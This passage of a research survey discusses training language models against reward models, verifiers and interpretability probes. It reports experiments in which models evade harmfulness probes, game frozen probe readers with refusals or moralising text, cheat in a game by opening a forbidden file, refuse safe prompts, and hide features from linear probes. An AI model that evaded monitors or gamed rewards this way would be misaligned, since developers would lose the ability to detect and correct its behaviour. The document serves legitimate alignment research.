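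Developers also have more control over the main opponent when training an overseer. Anyone can attack a published erased representation with any classifier for as long as they like, whereas a reward model's main opponent is a policy that the developer trains, with a known size and number of steps. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover. This is weaker than soundness against all provers, but a developer can test it meaningfully.

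To run such a test, the developer would freeze the overseer and train several new opponents against it, from different starting points and with different rewards. Each opponent should have at least as much capability and training as the policy the overseer will judge. The developer would then count the wrong answers the overseer accepts on labelled problems that neither it nor the opponents trained on. A pass applies only to policies about as strong as the opponents, so a more capable policy needs a new test.

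### Where labels run out

Both advantages depend on labels, because somebody has to know that the answer was wrong to count an attack as successful or train on it.

Even in mathematics, the labels can miss errors in reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues graded solutions in training by the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. Training on these labels does not directly reward a verifier for rejecting such a solution.

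Open-ended responses often have no label, so each method relies on a substitute. The disagreement method uses a second reward model, which may share the first one's errors. Beigi and colleagues check their examples of good responses against task-specific measures, but they acknowledge that an auditor may miss problems that come from the preference data itself. If annotators consistently preferred confident mistakes to hesitant correct answers, a reward model would learn the same preference, and the auditor would also treat confident mistakes as good responses.

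Tamber and colleagues avoid the problem for some attacks. A developer can tell that inserting an unrelated sentence should not improve a response without knowing how good the response is. Developers can therefore generate as many labels as they want, but only for changes whose effect on quality is obvious in advance, which excludes a subtle error in a medical explanation.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier without labels could rely on signals such as whether a model's answers are consistent or convincing. These substitutes are risky because verifiers that learned from a model's own judgements have ended up either approving almost everything or rejecting almost everything.

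Another possibility is to train on problems whose answers are known and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on a wide range of subjects could help, but they used a single set of problems, so they did not test this. Their human checkers also judged school mathematics, which most of them could probably have solved unaided with more time. These studies did not test whether legible solutions would help people judge work they could not do themselves.

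## Putting an interpretability probe in the training objective

A model's activations can hold information about a response that is missing from the text or hard to check there. A probe can turn this information into a training signal. Fitting the probe requires labeled examples, but it can then score millions of responses with little compute. However, developers also use probes to detect misbehavior, and a model trained on a probe's score may learn to get good scores without behaving better.

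### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a model answers a prompt with text A half the time and text B the other half, and a probe for harmfulness scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, so the average score is 0.5. If the model starts writing B 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.26 because its behaviour has improved. If it keeps writing both equally often but its activations change so that A also scores 0.2, the average falls to 0.2, but users get the same harmful text as before. Three design choices affect how easily training can change the activations without changing the behaviour.

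The designer can add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe, or subtract the score from the reward. Backpropagation directly pushes the activations towards a lower score on text the model has already written. The reward penalty only makes high-scoring texts less likely. The activations may still drift as the parameters change, but no gradient pushes them towards a lower score for the same text.

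The probe can read either the model being trained or a frozen copy of the starting model that processes the same text. With a frozen copy, a given text always gets the same score, so the model being trained can lower the penalty only by producing different text. This requires a second forward pass, through the copy, and the model may still learn to produce harmful text that the probe scores too low.

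Finally, the designer can keep the probe fixed or retrain it as the model trains. A fixed probe becomes misleading once the model's activations change. Retraining restores the signal, but backpropagating through a continually retrained probe is almost the same as gradient reversal and may eventually push the property into a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

### Comparing the choices

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) describes training two small language models, which initially complied with harmful requests, by backpropagating through harmfulness probes. With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes after every training step reduced harmfulness much further. New linear probes fitted to the finished models had ranking scores of 0.85 to 0.90, close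 to the starting models' 0.88 and 0.89 (0.5 is chance).

The objective penalised harmful activations but did not specify what a good answer looks like. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a chicken recipe for a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and many of the others were disrupted text.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated this experiment and compared it with using the score as a reward. Their reward came from the direction between average activations on harmful and harmless answers. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

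| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Ranking score of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the model being trained | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The rewards reduced harm more and left the original probe nearly intact, but the model refused a fifth of safe prompts. The original probe also kept a score of 0.84 to 0.86 when Fel and colleagues used it as a reward, so the gradient, rather than the choice of probe, caused the loss in the second row. After 400 updates with the gradient, the original probe scored 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once.

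The model still gamed a frozen copy through the text it wrote. In longer runs, its answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

Fel and colleagues also trained a model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised cheating from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe-based score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the score. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% with gradients and to between 87% and 90% without them. Refitting the probe restored its accuracy to 97% to 98% in every case. The reader with frozen parameters also led to the most honest play on chess puzzles not used in training. But this reader was a different model with 35 billion parameters, compared with 9 billion for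 the model being trained, so its size may explain the advantage.

The main evidence against frequent retraining comes from a toy network. Fel and colleagues repeatedly located the direction that encoded an unwanted feature and deleted it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could detect. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly and the network still used it. The 400-update language model run showed little sign of this, since nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04.

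A designer can also penalise a model for using a concept rather than for representing it. Fel and colleagues measured how strongly a language model's preference between two answers depended on a direction for sycophancy, and penalised that dependence during preference training. Sycophancy stayed near its starting level, and the model kept most of the training's benefits. The original direction's ranking score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted probe still separated the examples perfectly.

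### Rewards for correcting hallucinations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, here meaning factual claims that the evidence does not support. Checking such claims with a language model and web search is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning. They therefore paid that cost once, to label examples from Gemma 3 12B, and fitted four probes to the labels. The system works as follows:

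1. One probe finds the factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. During training, both read a frozen copy of the starting model.
4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of how legible and relevant the passage is.

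Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the language model with web search.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this reduction depended on running the probes while the model was in use. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the response as the model wrote it, which made later mistakes less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. According to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections from the untrained model gave 24.9 of those 35 points. The 58% figure also includes the effect of choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

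The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so the drop in errors did not come from making fewer claims. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though the score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The probes still worked on the trained model. When run on its activations, the two monitoring probes caught 56% of all hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The two reward probes are a harder test, because their scores were part of the reward and the monitoring probes' scores were not. They selected good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, but this comparison used a single run, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". One language model both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that this model makes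 consistently.

### Held-out and retrained probes

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested whether probes kept out of training stay reliable. They compared two ways of training a one-billion-parameter model that often gave toxic replies to toxic comments.

In preference training, the starting model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least toxic and most toxic replies, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. In a comparison run, a text classifier picked the replies instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce toxic comments while the loss included a fixed probe's score, with gradients passing through the probe.

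After training, Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes retrained on the finished model. The last three columns show their ranking scores.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
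| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The starting model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. Preference training reduced this rate, while fine-tuning raised it even with the probe penalty, which at best limited the increase. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the pairs were chosen with the probe before training began, so shifting the activations could not change which reply the model was trained to prefer.

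Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out score in preference training but did not reduce toxicity. In fine-tuning, one retrained probe recovered at least as much accuracy as the group of ten, so Wehner and Fritz consider large groups unnecessary when retraining is possible.

They warn that the results are noisy and come from one run per setting. With 100 test prompts, a rate of 35% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the drop from 38% to 35% could be due to chance. The lowest score in the table is also hard to explain, because probes retrained on the finished model did worse than the old ones.

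### Accurate probes that make poor rewards

If a score tracks success without causing it, raising the score doesn't improve success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this on a robot policy in simulation. A sparse autoencoder found features in the policy's activations that were associated with the task, its phases and its outcome. At each stage, a program chose the candidate actions that scored highest on these features. These actions scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four.

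Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate. But the experiment changed no parameters, so the policy could not have learned to shift its activations. The reward was a poor guide to success from the start, and neither a frozen copy nor a retrained probe would have fixed that.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, reports a similar gap in a small language model trained on arithmetic. A linear probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when the probe's score became part of the reward.

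### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule allows training on a model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on the tools that analyse how. The case for the rule has three premises:

- Penalising a bad thought that a tool detects encourages better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.
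- Hiding the thought can be easier for the model than giving it up.
- Developers need the tool afterwards to check whether the model is misbehaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made the first point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The best argument for the rule is that this kind of failure is hard to notice. A probe that the model has learned to evade gives the same reading as a probe on a well-behaved model, so developers would lose the warning when they needed it. A company with a product to release would also have little reason to look for damage that its tools do not show.

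The evidence on the first premise is mixed. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models trained against deception probes sometimes became honest and sometimes learned to satisfy the probe instead. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simply backpropagating through a probe teaches a model to fool it, but argues that rewards from a frozen copy avoid this. The comparisons by Fel and colleagues mostly support that argument. Goodfire has an interest in the answer because it sells a platform for shaping models in training, and both Fel's and Prasad's teams work there.

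Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the rule for straightforward training of language models but defends an exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. If a tool reads the beliefs and its reward updates only the desires, no gradient directly makes the beliefs harder to read. He later added that the reward will still reinforce a form of deception that arises by chance if the tool misses it. Any probe whose score serves as a reward has the same problem.

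Whether a model finds it easier to evade the probe than to change its behaviour depends on the task and on what the probe captures. Prasad and colleagues argue that their model found changing its behaviour easier. A model loses little by retracting a doubtful claim, and in the arithmetic game an honest strategy earned as much as cheating. In the toxicity study, fine-tuning on the training text rewarded what the probe penalised, and the probe achieved little. That run also backpropagated through a fixed probe, so the result cannot be attributed to the conflict between the two objectives alone. A probe that relies on features merely correlated with the concept would make evasion easier still.

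The reply to the third premise is to keep other checks out of training. Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This works only if training does not damage both sets. When Fel and colleagues backpropagated through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, so a probe at another layer was not an independent check. A safer set of held-out checks would include different kinds of tools, as well as tests of behaviour.

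Retrained probes are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because retraining requires labelled examples. Researchers could refit a harmfulness probe because they already knew which answers were harmful. If a model were hiding something that nobody had noticed, developers would have no labels for it and would depend on probes fitted earlier. It therefore matters whether the original probe still works, even if a new one works perfectly.

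Probes can become less accurate even when training doesn't use interpretability tools. In the toxicity study, held-out probes did worst after training with the text classifier, which never used the model's activations. But in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, two methods that evaluated only the text left the original probe almost unchanged. Developers therefore need to test their probes before and after any kind of training, using labelled cases excluded from that training. Fel and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their favourable results will hold for the largest models and longer training runs.
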